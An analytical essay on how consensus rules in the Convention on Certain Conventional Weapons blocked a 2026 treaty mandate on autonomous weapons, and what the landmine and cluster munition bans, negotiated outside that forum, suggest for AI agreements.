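# Negotiating narrow AI agreements outside consensus bodies: lessons from the landmine and cluster munition bans

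## Consensus bodies, narrow agreements and the question they raise

Several of the bodies in which states negotiate about weapons work by consensus, which means they adopt nothing while any participating state formally objects. Every state therefore has a veto. If a majority wants a strong agreement and other states object, it can stay and accept a weaker text that the objectors will allow, or leave and negotiate with the states that are willing. An agreement reached the second way will not include the objectors, which are often the states with the largest arsenals.

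Twice in recent decades a majority left. One group of states wrote the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in the Ottawa process of 1996 and 1997. Another wrote the ban on cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bomblets over an area, in the Oslo process of 2007 and 2008. Diplomats had failed to get either ban in a consensus body first. Taking a negotiation out of such a body, into a process that can conclude without the objecting states, is an exit. (A state that quits a treaty it has already joined does something different: it withdraws.)

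States now face the same choice over artificial intelligence. In November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and others kept the 128 parties to the main treaty on conventional weapons from opening treaty talks on autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. States that want rules for such weapons, or for the most capable civilian AI models, might copy the mine and cluster munition bans. Whether they should depends on how a small agreement among willing states affects the chances of a larger one.

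### Treaties, protocols and declarations

A treaty is a written agreement that states accept as binding in international law. A protocol, as the term is used here, is a treaty attached to an earlier treaty. A political declaration is a public commitment without legal force, though a state that breaks it may damage its reputation.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, Ebo and Prizeman (2026), officials of the UN's disarmament office writing in their own names, point out that a state can let a treaty text pass by consensus and then never join the treaty. This raises the question of why a state would block a treaty it could simply stay out of. Presumably it does so because treaties affect outsiders too. A ban can make a weapon disreputable, or make a state's allies reluctant to help it use the weapon. It can also contribute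 to customary international law, the rules that arise from what states consistently do and accept as law, which can bind states that never signed the treaty.

Political texts are easier to agree on than legally binding ones, but they are also easier to disregard. In 2001 states met to deal with the illicit trade in small arms. The original idea was a legally binding instrument, but Ebo and Prizeman recount that states adopted a political framework by consensus instead. Russia distanced itself from a UN framework on managing ammunition, and told a follow-up meeting in 2025 that it did not intend to comply.

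### How the CCW works

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) blocked both bans. Formally the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980), it is a framework treaty whose main text covers general matters such as joining, amending and leaving, while five protocols contain the rules about weapons. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may add others at any time. The table summarises the rules and gives membership figures from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

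| Protocol | Year | Main rule | Parties, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | No weapons that injure mainly by fragments X-rays cannot detect | 119 |
| II | 1980, amended 1996 | Limits on mines, booby traps and similar devices | 106 (amended version) |
| III | 1980 | No attacks on civilians with weapons primarily designed to burn | 115 |
| IV | 1995 | No use or transfer of lasers designed to blind permanently | 109 |
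| V | 2003 | Duties to clear unexploded and abandoned munitions | 97 |

At that date 126 states belonged to the CCW itself, so no protocol covered all of them. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth, according to Løvold (2026) in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. It would also be the first in more than twenty years.

Article 7 governs wars involving states with different commitments. Suppose states A and B have accepted a protocol and C has not. A and B must still observe it towards each other. They owe C nothing under it unless C accepts and applies the protocol for that conflict and gives notice that it is doing so. Withdrawal takes a year, and a state at war when the year runs out remains bound until the conflict ends.

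The treaty does not use the word "consensus", as Tim Caughley, then a fellow at the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in a post on Disarmament Insight (2011). The requirement comes from Article 8, which provides that new protocols "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention". States adopted the Convention by consensus, so new protocols need consensus too. The rules of procedure do not use the word either, and on decisions they only refer back to Article 8. Some states had opposed a strict consensus rule in 1980. They accepted adoption by consensus because few disagreements over the text remained, and they did not think they were settling the principle for good. Caughley concluded that a protocol needs consensus but many lesser decisions do not.

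In practice, states have done the opposite. They set up their current expert group on autonomous weapons with a mandate, reproduced in UNODA (2025), to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". A single objection can therefore block the group's report, the later decision to negotiate, or the finished protocol.

Article 8 offers a way around the middle step by letting a majority of the parties call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign brief from Stop Killer Robots, puts the number needed at 65. But the adoption clause still applies at the end of such a conference, so a single state could block the protocol. Article 8 also invites states outside the CCW to take part, which adds possible objectors.

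A chair working by consensus usually proposes a decision, waits for objections and, if there are none, declares it adopted. The machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026) records an example from a preparatory meeting in September 2026, where the chair confirmed the rules of procedure with the words "I see no objections. It is so decided." This step is normally a formality, but Russia had just agreed to it on condition that non-governmental organisations keep to their specialities and accuse no state of anything, and had added that otherwise its agreement would be void. The chair took note and carried on. In November 2024, Russia had attached restrictions on observers to the same step, and the parties had to hold their annual meeting in informal mode, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting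 made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024).

### The case for consensus, and the case against it

A serious argument for consensus is that it helps bring in the states that have the weapons, which are the states where rules about weapons matter most. The CCW's drafters recognised their importance in its preamble, which asks all states to join, "especially the militarily significant States". A government has less reason to stay away if others cannot outvote it. Ebo and Prizeman credit the consensus rule with bringing militarily significant states into the CCW, and they observe that states sceptical of any new law have taken part in its talks on autonomous weapons. Although a state that has approved every line of a text is not obliged to join, it has fewer excuses for refusing.

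A good test case from Caughley's post is the draft protocol on cluster munitions that the CCW considered in 2011, which would largely have confined its prohibition to munitions more than thirty years old. Most supporters of the Oslo treaty, which bans the weapon outright, were opposed or indifferent. Others liked the draft because it might draw in major producers and users that would not accept a full ban. They had a point, since a modest rule that covers the largest stockpiles could, in principle, take more weapons out of service than a complete ban among states that own few.

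Critics reply that the drawbacks of requiring consensus are too great. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) describes consensus as leading to the lowest common denominator, and recounts how Russia held up the agenda of a five-day meeting in March 2022 for two days. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, so one might discount its account somewhat, but Ebo and Prizeman, who have no such campaign, describe consensus working the same way. They add that when one delegation objects, others that share its view can keep quiet and avoid blame. The Conference on Disarmament, the UN's standing forum for arms treaties, also works by consensus, and has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years.

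The best argument against the rule, to my mind the one that reaches furthest, would be that voting helps even when nobody votes.

Caughley argued in the same Disarmament Insight post that the option of a vote makes negotiators focus and raises the level at which they compromise. An objector who might lose a vote has a reason to bargain. Members of the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons may decide substantive matters by a two-thirds majority, but they took every decision at their first three meetings by consensus.

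A voting rule has little effect, however, if everyone knows nobody will use it. The review conferences of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may also vote on substance once efforts to reach consensus fail. They have never adopted a decision that way, because most members think a contested outcome would be politically weak. The two most recent conferences that Ebo and Prizeman cover produced no substantive outcome.

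States can also leave a consensus process late and keep the text they negotiated there. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at the end of its negotiation in March 2013. Its supporters took the finished text to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote, and it passed there in April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

### Scope, depth and participation

People often call an agreement "weak" or "limited" without saying whether they mean its scope, depth or participation. Scope is how much conduct or technology the agreement covers. Depth is how much it changes what its members would otherwise do. Participation is how many states join, and whether they include the ones that matter most.

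The mine ban covers only one class of weapon, but it is a deep agreement for an army that has mines in its depots and war plans. Its members may not use, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or help anyone else to do so. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten. The Pact for the Future, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in September 2024, is broad but shallow. Its subjects range from disarmament to human rights, and Russia said before the adoption that it was simply a declaration and created no new obligations.

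Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, draw on work by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who found that the success of a weapons ban depends on both how many states support it and which states they are. In 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-weapon state took part in the negotiations. The treaty's prohibition is total on paper, but it changes little for a member that had no nuclear weapons and wanted none. The depth of an agreement therefore depends partly on who has joined.

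Ebo and Prizeman suggest in a footnote that the kind of rule matters. Looser decision procedures might win broad support for some humanitarian norms about the conduct of war, but measures on the possession of nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that possess them.

Depth is also the hardest of these properties to observe, because it depends on what states would have done without the agreement. Scharre and Lamberth say that the ban on blinding lasers has worked remarkably well. States have shown restraint, but if their armed forces had little use for such lasers anyway, the ban was shallow even if compliance was perfect.

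Negotiators tend to get broad participation but weaker commitments in a consensus body, and stronger commitments from fewer states after leaving it. Narrowing the scope of an agreement can ease this trade-off, because states that will not accept rules for a whole technology may accept a strict rule for one use of it. Crootof's finding that narrow, clearly defined bans are more likely to be effective is consistent with this. For AI, the narrow agreement would be a carve-out, in which a single use or type of AI is regulated separately from the wider debate.

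### Momentum or lock-in

Advocates make two rival predictions about what happens after a limited first agreement, and both sides tend to state them too loosely for any evidence to count against them.

The momentum prediction is that a limited first agreement makes a wider or deeper one more likely. If this is right, members should later add subjects or tighten duties, using the first agreement's definitions and meetings, and some outside states should join or change their conduct. The prediction would be weakened if the text stayed the same for decades while the problem grew and outside states did not change their conduct.

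The lock-in prediction is that the first agreement makes a wider or deeper one less likely. If it is correct, we would expect states to cite the existing text as a reason to refuse anything more, proposals to amend it to fail, and armed forces to develop whatever it omits and defend that as lawful. The prediction is wrong in a particular case if states soon amend or replace the text and the argument that the old one is enough persuades few of them.

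The order of events proves little by itself. CCW members tightened their protocol on mines in May 1996, and negotiators outside the CCW completed a total ban in September 1997. The weaker protocol plainly did not prevent a stronger agreement. But Human Rights Watch traces the ban to frustration with that protocol. This is hardly momentum in the intended sense, since states went elsewhere instead of building on the protocol.

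The CCW's other protocols have also had mixed results. Natalie Nunn, a legal consultant, argues in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) that the early, narrow ban on blinding lasers shaped how the technology developed. In the protocol on incendiary weapons, by contrast, the words "primarily designed" left room for a long dispute about which munitions it covers. Both agreements were narrow and came out of the same forum under the same consensus rule, so narrowness alone cannot explain why one held up better than the other. The explanation has to come from how states drafted each rule, how much they valued the weapon, and what they did afterward.

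## How the consensus rule stopped a treaty on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW since 2014 but have not started negotiating a treaty. They held informal meetings of experts for three years, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts at the Fifth Review Conference in 2016. The group has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any party may take part, and delegates speak for their governments. The parties decide what the group should do next at review conferences, which are held about every five years.

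The group can do only what its mandate allows, so much of the argument has been about the few words that describe its task.

### From "possible measures" to a draft text

In an earlier round, Russia and the United States objected even to describing human control and autonomy as critical issues for discussion, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. Russia also objected to naming possible outcomes of the group's work.

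At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, guardian of the Geneva Conventions, pressed for treaty negotiations to begin. The parties agreed only to keep talking, according to The National's *UN talks fail to reach agreement on killer robots* (2021). They told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), which could range from a treaty to an exchange of good practice.

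In November 2023 they went further and gave the group a new task, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" and to do so "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument is any formal text that states agree on, binding or not, and its elements are the paragraphs from which they might later build one. The group's chair, Dutch disarmament ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called this "a carefully crafted formula" in a briefing, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, published by the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament. The wording suited both camps because supporters of a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft, while opponents had conceded nothing about legal form.

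In den Bosch introduced a "rolling text" in 2024, a draft that he revised as delegations commented on it. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) met formally for thirty days over three years, with many informal consultations in between. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the December 2025 version, opened with a proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any state could therefore reopen any paragraph until the last day. Even the opening description of an autonomous weapon still had words in square brackets, which mark wording that at least one delegation has not accepted.

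Support for the draft grew nonetheless, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. By the end of that year 46 countries had taken this position, and by 4 September 2026 the total was 76, partly because of a group statement by the African parties. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

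The parties had little chance to act on this at their annual meeting in November 2025, which lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026.

### The expert group's report

The group's final session began on 31 August 2026. The chair reminded delegates of their mandate and added, "Nothing less, but also nothing more", according to the United Nations transcript (2026). On the last day, 4 September, the Reuters report *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) described an agreement as still in doubt. The group did adopt a report by consensus that day.

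In den Bosch presented it to the review conference's preparatory committee a week later, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting. The agreed elements included a description of the weapons, a statement that international humanitarian law (the law on conduct in war) applies to them, and a requirement for human judgement and control. They also covered responsibility for a weapon's use and ways to reduce risk over its life. In den Bosch called this "a monumental result".

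Austria was more critical. Its delegate told the same meeting that the outcome was well below expectations, because a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute and important paragraphs had disappeared. Even so, Austria thought the remaining common ground was a solid basis for negotiation. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2026 post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, has the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?" The question is fair, because states accepted the text for such different reasons.

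The ICRC and the 76 states gave their endorsements before these late changes, when the text was stronger than the one the group adopted. In August the ICRC called the elements in the draft report a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a binding instrument. The 76 states endorsed versions that were under discussion between May 2025 and the start of the last session.

At the end of its report, the group recommended that the review conference endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the work should continue. This left the conference to decide in November whether to negotiate a treaty.

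### What states proposed before the conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama moved first, proposing in October that the expert group negotiate a protocol over 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft that year. They specified no prohibitions, as Løvold reported, but wanted negotiators to build on the September elements.

Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the conference committee on the subject, proposed a slower timetable on 23 October. His draft mandate allowed fifteen days of negotiation in each of 2027 and 2028, with a "draft protocol" at the end (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Because a protocol is a treaty, the mandate would have settled the legal form before the talks began.

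Other governments had stated their positions in the preparatory committee in September. Austria warned that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing. Russia wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". Britain asked for a mandate that could command broad support and preserve the September consensus, and took no position there on whether the result should be binding. China hoped for a "mutually acceptable" one. Under a consensus rule, the neutral-sounding British and Chinese wording favours the states that want least, since a mandate that everybody can accept has to be one that Russia and the United States can accept.

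### Five days and a night in November

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, asked delegates for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for 'killer robots'* (2026). Russia meanwhile held up the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, as described in Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The United States then proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

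Early in the week, a clear majority still backed Schialer's proposal, and a dozen states wanted the deadline shortened to one year. The account of how the wording changed after that comes from *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the decisive meetings were closed. News organisations with no stake in the matter confirm the final text, but not each step that led to it.

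| Stage | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | Negotiations on a "draft protocol", to finish by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
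| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

On Thursday delegates disagreed partly about the purpose of a new text. They had drafted a heavily qualified sentence under which it would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Friday afternoon's "framework protocol" kept that emphasis. It also puzzled people, because the CCW is already a framework convention and nobody seemed sure what a framework protocol within it would do.

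The larger concession came during the night, when the treaty's supporters gave up the word "protocol". The text now referred only to "an instrument", which need not be legally binding, so states could work on it for two years and finish with a political declaration. Russia still refused. It reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 both expressions were gone. The mandate no longer mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase Guterres had used on Monday, even as something the instrument might contain.

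According to JURIST, the expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

Losing the word "protocol" probably hurt the supporters more than losing "negotiate". A mandate to "elaborate" can still produce a treaty. In 2019 a Russian-sponsored UN General Assembly resolution set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee finished a binding treaty in 2024. Unlike that committee's mandate, the CCW's new mandate does not specify a convention as the product, so the states that refused to promise a treaty in 2026 can refuse again when the group makes its recommendation.

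### Why the objectors objected

Russia gave its reasons in the September preparatory committee. It argued that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that nobody had made a convincing case for additional restrictions in advance. It expected autonomous weapons to bring large advantages, including less of the harm that humanitarian law exists to limit. It said human control was important, but that each state should decide how to exercise it. In November Russia also cited a working paper it had submitted in 2024, in which it argued that the group must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

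The two sides are closer than the voting suggests, since both accept that the law of war applies and that people should keep control of these weapons. They disagree about who decides what that law requires when a machine picks the target. Most governments at the conference said the drafters of the existing rules did not have automated targeting in mind. Austria had said in September that many different national interpretations would undermine the law. That seems right, because if each state decides what its own duty requires, the duty will mostly constrain states that would have been careful anyway.

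Russia's better argument is that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. If a weapon could tell a soldier from a civilian more reliably than a frightened young recruit can, banning it might lead to more deaths. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is a moral wrong that better technology cannot fix. Governments that judge weapons by their results will not find this persuasive. But the possibility of reducing harm is a reason to oppose a broad ban, and hardly a reason to oppose restrictions on where and how armed forces use such weapons. Russia still would not accept a mandate that mentioned restrictions.

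The United States focused on the form of any agreement, preferring voluntary, non-binding norms to treaty prohibitions. A US State Department spokesman declined to comment on Schialer's draft while talks were under way. An Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), gave a blunter explanation, that Russia, the United States and other leading developers of AI weapons want fewer restrictions. This is the reporter's interpretation, not a reason either government gave, but it fits what they did.

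Russia has also insisted that the CCW is the best place for the subject and that moving it elsewhere would be counterproductive. A state that wants no new rules has an interest in keeping the talks where it holds a veto. But some states that don't oppose new rules also favor the CCW. Britain told the preparatory committee that the CCW was "uniquely suited" to advancing the work and grounding it in international humanitarian law.

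### What the counts of support measure

On 29 October 2026, while diplomats in Geneva were arguing over Schialer's draft, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee (the First Committee) passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in New York by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Campaigners have published other totals, and people often quote these figures as if they all measured support for a treaty.

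| States | Date | What a state did to be counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 163 | 29 October 2026 | Voted to call on the CCW to advance to negotiations on "an instrument" | Løvold |
| 130 | Cumulative, to September 2026 | Expressed general support for a binding instrument at some point | Automated Decision Research |
| 98 | Middle of the November conference | Supported a binding instrument or was open to negotiating one | JURIST, citing Stop Killer Robots |
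| 76 | Cumulative, to 4 September 2026 | Accepted the expert group's draft elements as a basis for negotiations | Automated Decision Research |

The October resolution won the largest majority but called for the least. It sought negotiations on "an instrument" without requiring that it be binding, so governments that wanted only voluntary guidelines could vote for it. All 193 UN members may vote in the First Committee, including dozens that do not belong to the CCW. A General Assembly resolution is also only a recommendation, so a yes vote commits a government to little. The no votes may be more informative, because Russia and the United States opposed even this wording. Three weeks later, Russia refused to "negotiate" an instrument, although the conference had already left open whether it would be legally binding.

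The figure of 98 concerns the harder question of a binding text. Campaign staff compiled it by classifying statements they heard, not from a vote, and their category combines governments that want a treaty with governments that would merely not block negotiations on one. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss news report that puts the number in favour at nearly 100, so the order of magnitude is probably right. The figure of 130 is larger because it includes statements made over many years, and some of those governments may since have become less supportive.

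For the CCW itself, it may matter most that 70 of the 76 are parties, five more than the 65 needed to call a negotiating conference under Article 8. However, the supporters had committed themselves to consensus. In the joint statement that Brazil delivered in September, 47 countries said they were determined to work with all delegations "towards a consensus outcome".

These totals do not measure how much a government cares about the issue or how hard it will work at the talks. Automated Decision Research also counted who spoke at the expert group's session in March 2026. Only 26 countries made five or more contributions, and Russia made the most. Of those 26, 13 supported a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not declared a position. Supporters therefore made up half of the most active states, compared with 97 per cent of the votes cast in New York.

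### The General Assembly's own track

The October resolution was the latest in a series. In 2023 Austria and 43 co-sponsors put forward the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. According to the ICRC, 164 states supported it, stressing the urgent need to address the concerns such weapons raise. The Assembly has taken up the subject every autumn since. Under resolution 79/62, passed in December 2024, it held informal consultations in New York in May 2025, which were open to states outside the CCW as well as to CCW parties.

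These consultations let more countries state their views but could not produce an agreed text. In den Bosch used them to explain the Geneva mandate, which he read out word for word. Supporters of a treaty were mainly using New York to put pressure on the Geneva talks and had not yet made it a rival venue. As late as August 2026, Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called the November conference the "clearest path available" to binding rules in a joint appeal, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

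The number of votes in favour hardly changed, from 164 in 2023 to 163 in 2026, even though the request had become more demanding. This could mean that support is firm. It also suggests that support in the Assembly has reached its limit and that the objectors would learn nothing new from another large majority.

### Half full or half empty

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, called the November outcome a "significant achievement", but conceded that it could be viewed positively or negatively, given Guterres's hopes for a binding deal in 2026. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, welcomed a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument" and called it a significant step forward. On this view, a binding treaty remains possible because the parties have only postponed the question of legal form.

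JURIST quotes the ICRC as regretting that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, said states were putting off the problem for two more years. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thought the result cast doubt on the viability of the whole negotiating framework, and Løvold concluded that states serious about the problem would now have to pursue it elsewhere.

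The two sides are judging the November 2026 mandate against different starting points. In 2021 the group's task was to elaborate "possible measures", and in 2023 it was to formulate "elements of an instrument". The new mandate is to elaborate the instrument itself, so officials can fairly call it an advance. But it is a heavy defeat compared with the protocol that most of the conference had supported on Tuesday.

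Any of the treaty's supporters could also have vetoed the text. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol or left the outcome unspecified, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". Belgium had warned in October that failing to adopt a treaty mandate would badly weaken confidence in the CCW. Yet no supporter blocked the text. Negotiators told NPR that it was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still function.

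Every state has the same formal veto, but it is worth much more to a state that is content with the status quo. If the conference had collapsed, Russia would have lost very little and kept its freedom to develop these weapons, while Austria would have lost the expert group and the September elements. States can credibly threaten to walk out only if they have another negotiation to turn to, and in November 2026 the treaty's supporters had not prepared one.

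The same imbalance will probably return in 2028, when a binding result will again require Russia and the United States to accept what they have just refused. They could change their minds, and two years of drafting might narrow the differences. But the new mandate gives the objectors no reason to hurry, and armed forces will keep acquiring the weapons in the meantime.

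## How states negotiated the mine and cluster munition bans outside the consensus body

For both bans, a government offered to organise work outside the CCW while talks there were still under way. In April 1996, Canada announced a strategy meeting on tackling anti-personnel mines outside the CCW, whose own talks on mines had another month to run. In October 2006, Norway pledged to lead work on an international ban on cluster munitions, and the CCW failed to agree on a negotiating mandate that November. These dates come from Petrova's *Humanitarian Arms Control I* (2025), a course unit by a professor at the Institut Barcelona d'Estudis Internacionals. Human Rights Watch presents both exits as responses to a failed consensus forum, which is accurate but incomplete, because both governments made their offers before the CCW talks had ended.

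### The Ottawa process, 1996 to 1997

An anti-personnel mine is a small explosive that goes off when a person steps on or disturbs it, and it can stay live for decades. The simplest models cost as little as three dollars. Petrova gives one estimate of about 26,000 mine victims a year in the 1990s. Six non-governmental organisations, including Human Rights Watch, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992.

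The campaigners went to the CCW first. They persuaded France to call for a conference to review the treaty, and the conference opened in October 1995. Meanwhile, some governments were changing their own policies. In March 1995 Belgium became the first country to outlaw the weapon, and in June Norway's parliament told its government to work for a complete ban. Canada and Switzerland backed an immediate international ban in November. A government that has already given up a weapon, or is about to, risks little by proposing that others do the same.

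In May 1996 the CCW talks ended with an amended mine protocol. It banned mines that detectors cannot find, tightened the rules on recording, marking and clearing minefields, and strengthened the requirements for mechanisms that make a mine harmless after a time. But armed forces could still lay anti-personnel mines that met these conditions, and self-deactivating mines were unreliable and gave clearance teams much the same trouble as older ones. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister at the time, later complained that consensus had left the talks "held hostage to the position of the most recalcitrant members".

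Canada held its meeting in Ottawa on 3–5 October 1996. According to Human Rights Watch, 75 states attended. Only states that had endorsed a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a ban could take part. At the close, Axworthy challenged them to return at the end of 1997 to sign a treaty, which left 14 months to negotiate one and persuade governments to accept it.

Canada led the work with a core group that included Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. Several of them hosted meetings. Austria held the first conference on the treaty's provisions in Vienna in February 1997, and Germany held a technical meeting on verification and compliance in Bonn in April. In May, 25 African governments meeting in Johannesburg committed to signing the treaty, which was still being drafted. Belgium hosted another preparatory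 conference in Brussels in June. Between these meetings, the Red Cross, campaigners and supportive governments organised regional seminars in cities including Harare and Ashgabat, partly to win over mine-affected countries.

The organisers also decided in Brussels who would negotiate. To take full part in the final talks, a state had to sign the Brussels Declaration, which committed it to negotiating a ban by the end of 1997. Other states could attend only as observers, as could UN agencies, the Red Cross and the campaign, so a government that rejected this goal could not help write the treaty.

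The final negotiations involved 120 states and ran in Oslo from 1 to 18 September 1997. Substantive changes to the draft needed a two-thirds majority, a rule the organisers took from the conference that wrote the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions.

In Oslo, the United States asked for a geographic exception for Korea, looser definitions, and provisions that would have delayed the treaty's entry into force. In the CCW it could have withheld its consent until it got these changes, but in Oslo it needed the support of two-thirds of the voting states, and it did not get the changes. Human Rights Watch credits the landmine campaign's lobbying for the refusal. The lobbying may well have strengthened some governments' resolve, but they were able to refuse because the treaty did not depend on American agreement.

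States adopted the treaty on 18 September without using the voting rule, and the United States stayed out. States signed it in Ottawa on 3–4 December, on Axworthy's schedule. Human Rights Watch counts 121 signatures, while Petrova counts 122. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999.

### The Oslo process, 2006 to 2008

Cluster munitions reached the CCW's agenda indirectly, through discussions of unexploded munitions in general that began in 2001. In November 2003 the CCW's members adopted the protocol on clearing unexploded munitions, but it did not restrict the use of cluster munitions, which was one of the main causes of the problem. In the same month a group of organisations launched the Cluster Munition Coalition to press for further measures.

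During the war in Lebanon in July and August 2006, Israel used cluster munitions heavily and Hezbollah also used some. Thirty states proposed that the CCW's Third Review Conference, due that November, mandate negotiations on a protocol covering the weapon. Several other states objected, which was enough to block the proposal. On the last day of the conference, Norway announced a process to ban cluster munitions "that have unacceptable humanitarian consequences".

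Norway convened the first meeting in February 2007, where 46 states endorsed the Oslo Declaration. They aimed for a legally binding ban on cluster munitions by the end of 2008, in a treaty that would also oblige members to destroy stockpiles, clear contaminated land and help victims. Conferences followed in Lima in May 2007, Vienna in December and Wellington in February 2008, and participation grew to more than 100 states. Norway set up a sponsorship programme for states with few resources and ran it with help from the UN Development Programme. States also held regional meetings, including one in Belgrade for countries where cluster munitions had been used.

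The core group consisted of Norway, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru. It wrote the discussion papers and treaty drafts itself and revised them after each conference. It also avoided the UN practice of printing every rival wording in square brackets, which lets a delegation keep its preferred wording in the text by refusing to drop it. In the Oslo process, a delegation had to convince the drafters, or propose an amendment and find support for it.

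The Wellington conference had the same function as the Brussels conference in the landmine process. States that endorsed the Wellington Declaration, and so agreed to negotiate from the existing draft, could take part in the final conference in Dublin in May 2008. The rules in Dublin allowed a two-thirds vote on matters of substance, and the conference president could put the whole treaty to a vote if agreement proved impossible. No vote was needed, and the 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions by acclamation on 30 May, 15 months after the first Oslo meeting. It opened for signature in Oslo that December and entered into force on 1 August 2010.

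The cluster munition negotiation was the harder of the two, so it may be the better guide to what states can achieve by leaving a consensus body. Petrova points out that armed forces valued cluster munitions more than mines, that the humanitarian problem was smaller, and that fewer states led the effort. Some of the mine ban's firmest supporters resisted this one. Australia, Britain, France and the Netherlands took part but opposed a comprehensive ban until the end, preferring to prohibit only older munitions with high failure rates. All four later joined the treaty, although it banned every cluster munition they owned, including recent purchases.

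In Petrova's account, the four governments gave way because they had become "rhetorically entrapped". They had accepted that the purpose was to prevent unacceptable harm to civilians, so they had to show that the weapons they wanted to keep did not cause it. This was difficult. Manufacturers of a fairly modern type of bomblet claimed that only 1 or 2 per cent failed to explode, but a 2007 study of Israel's use of it in Lebanon found a failure rate close to 10 per cent. Even if the governments simply decided they could manage without the weapon, the pressure of the negotiation must have had something to do with it, since they had argued the opposite for more than a year.

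### What each part of the method prevented

Bonnie Docherty, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, wrote the Human Rights Watch study of these processes and summarized its lessons in Just Security (2023). She names four features that made the Oslo process work: a common goal that participants committed to at the start, a deadline agreed early, the ability to vote, and openness to a wide range of participants. She finds the same features in the Ottawa process and in the negotiation of the nuclear weapons prohibition treaty. A fifth feature, a government willing to host, appears throughout her account, though she doesn't list it.

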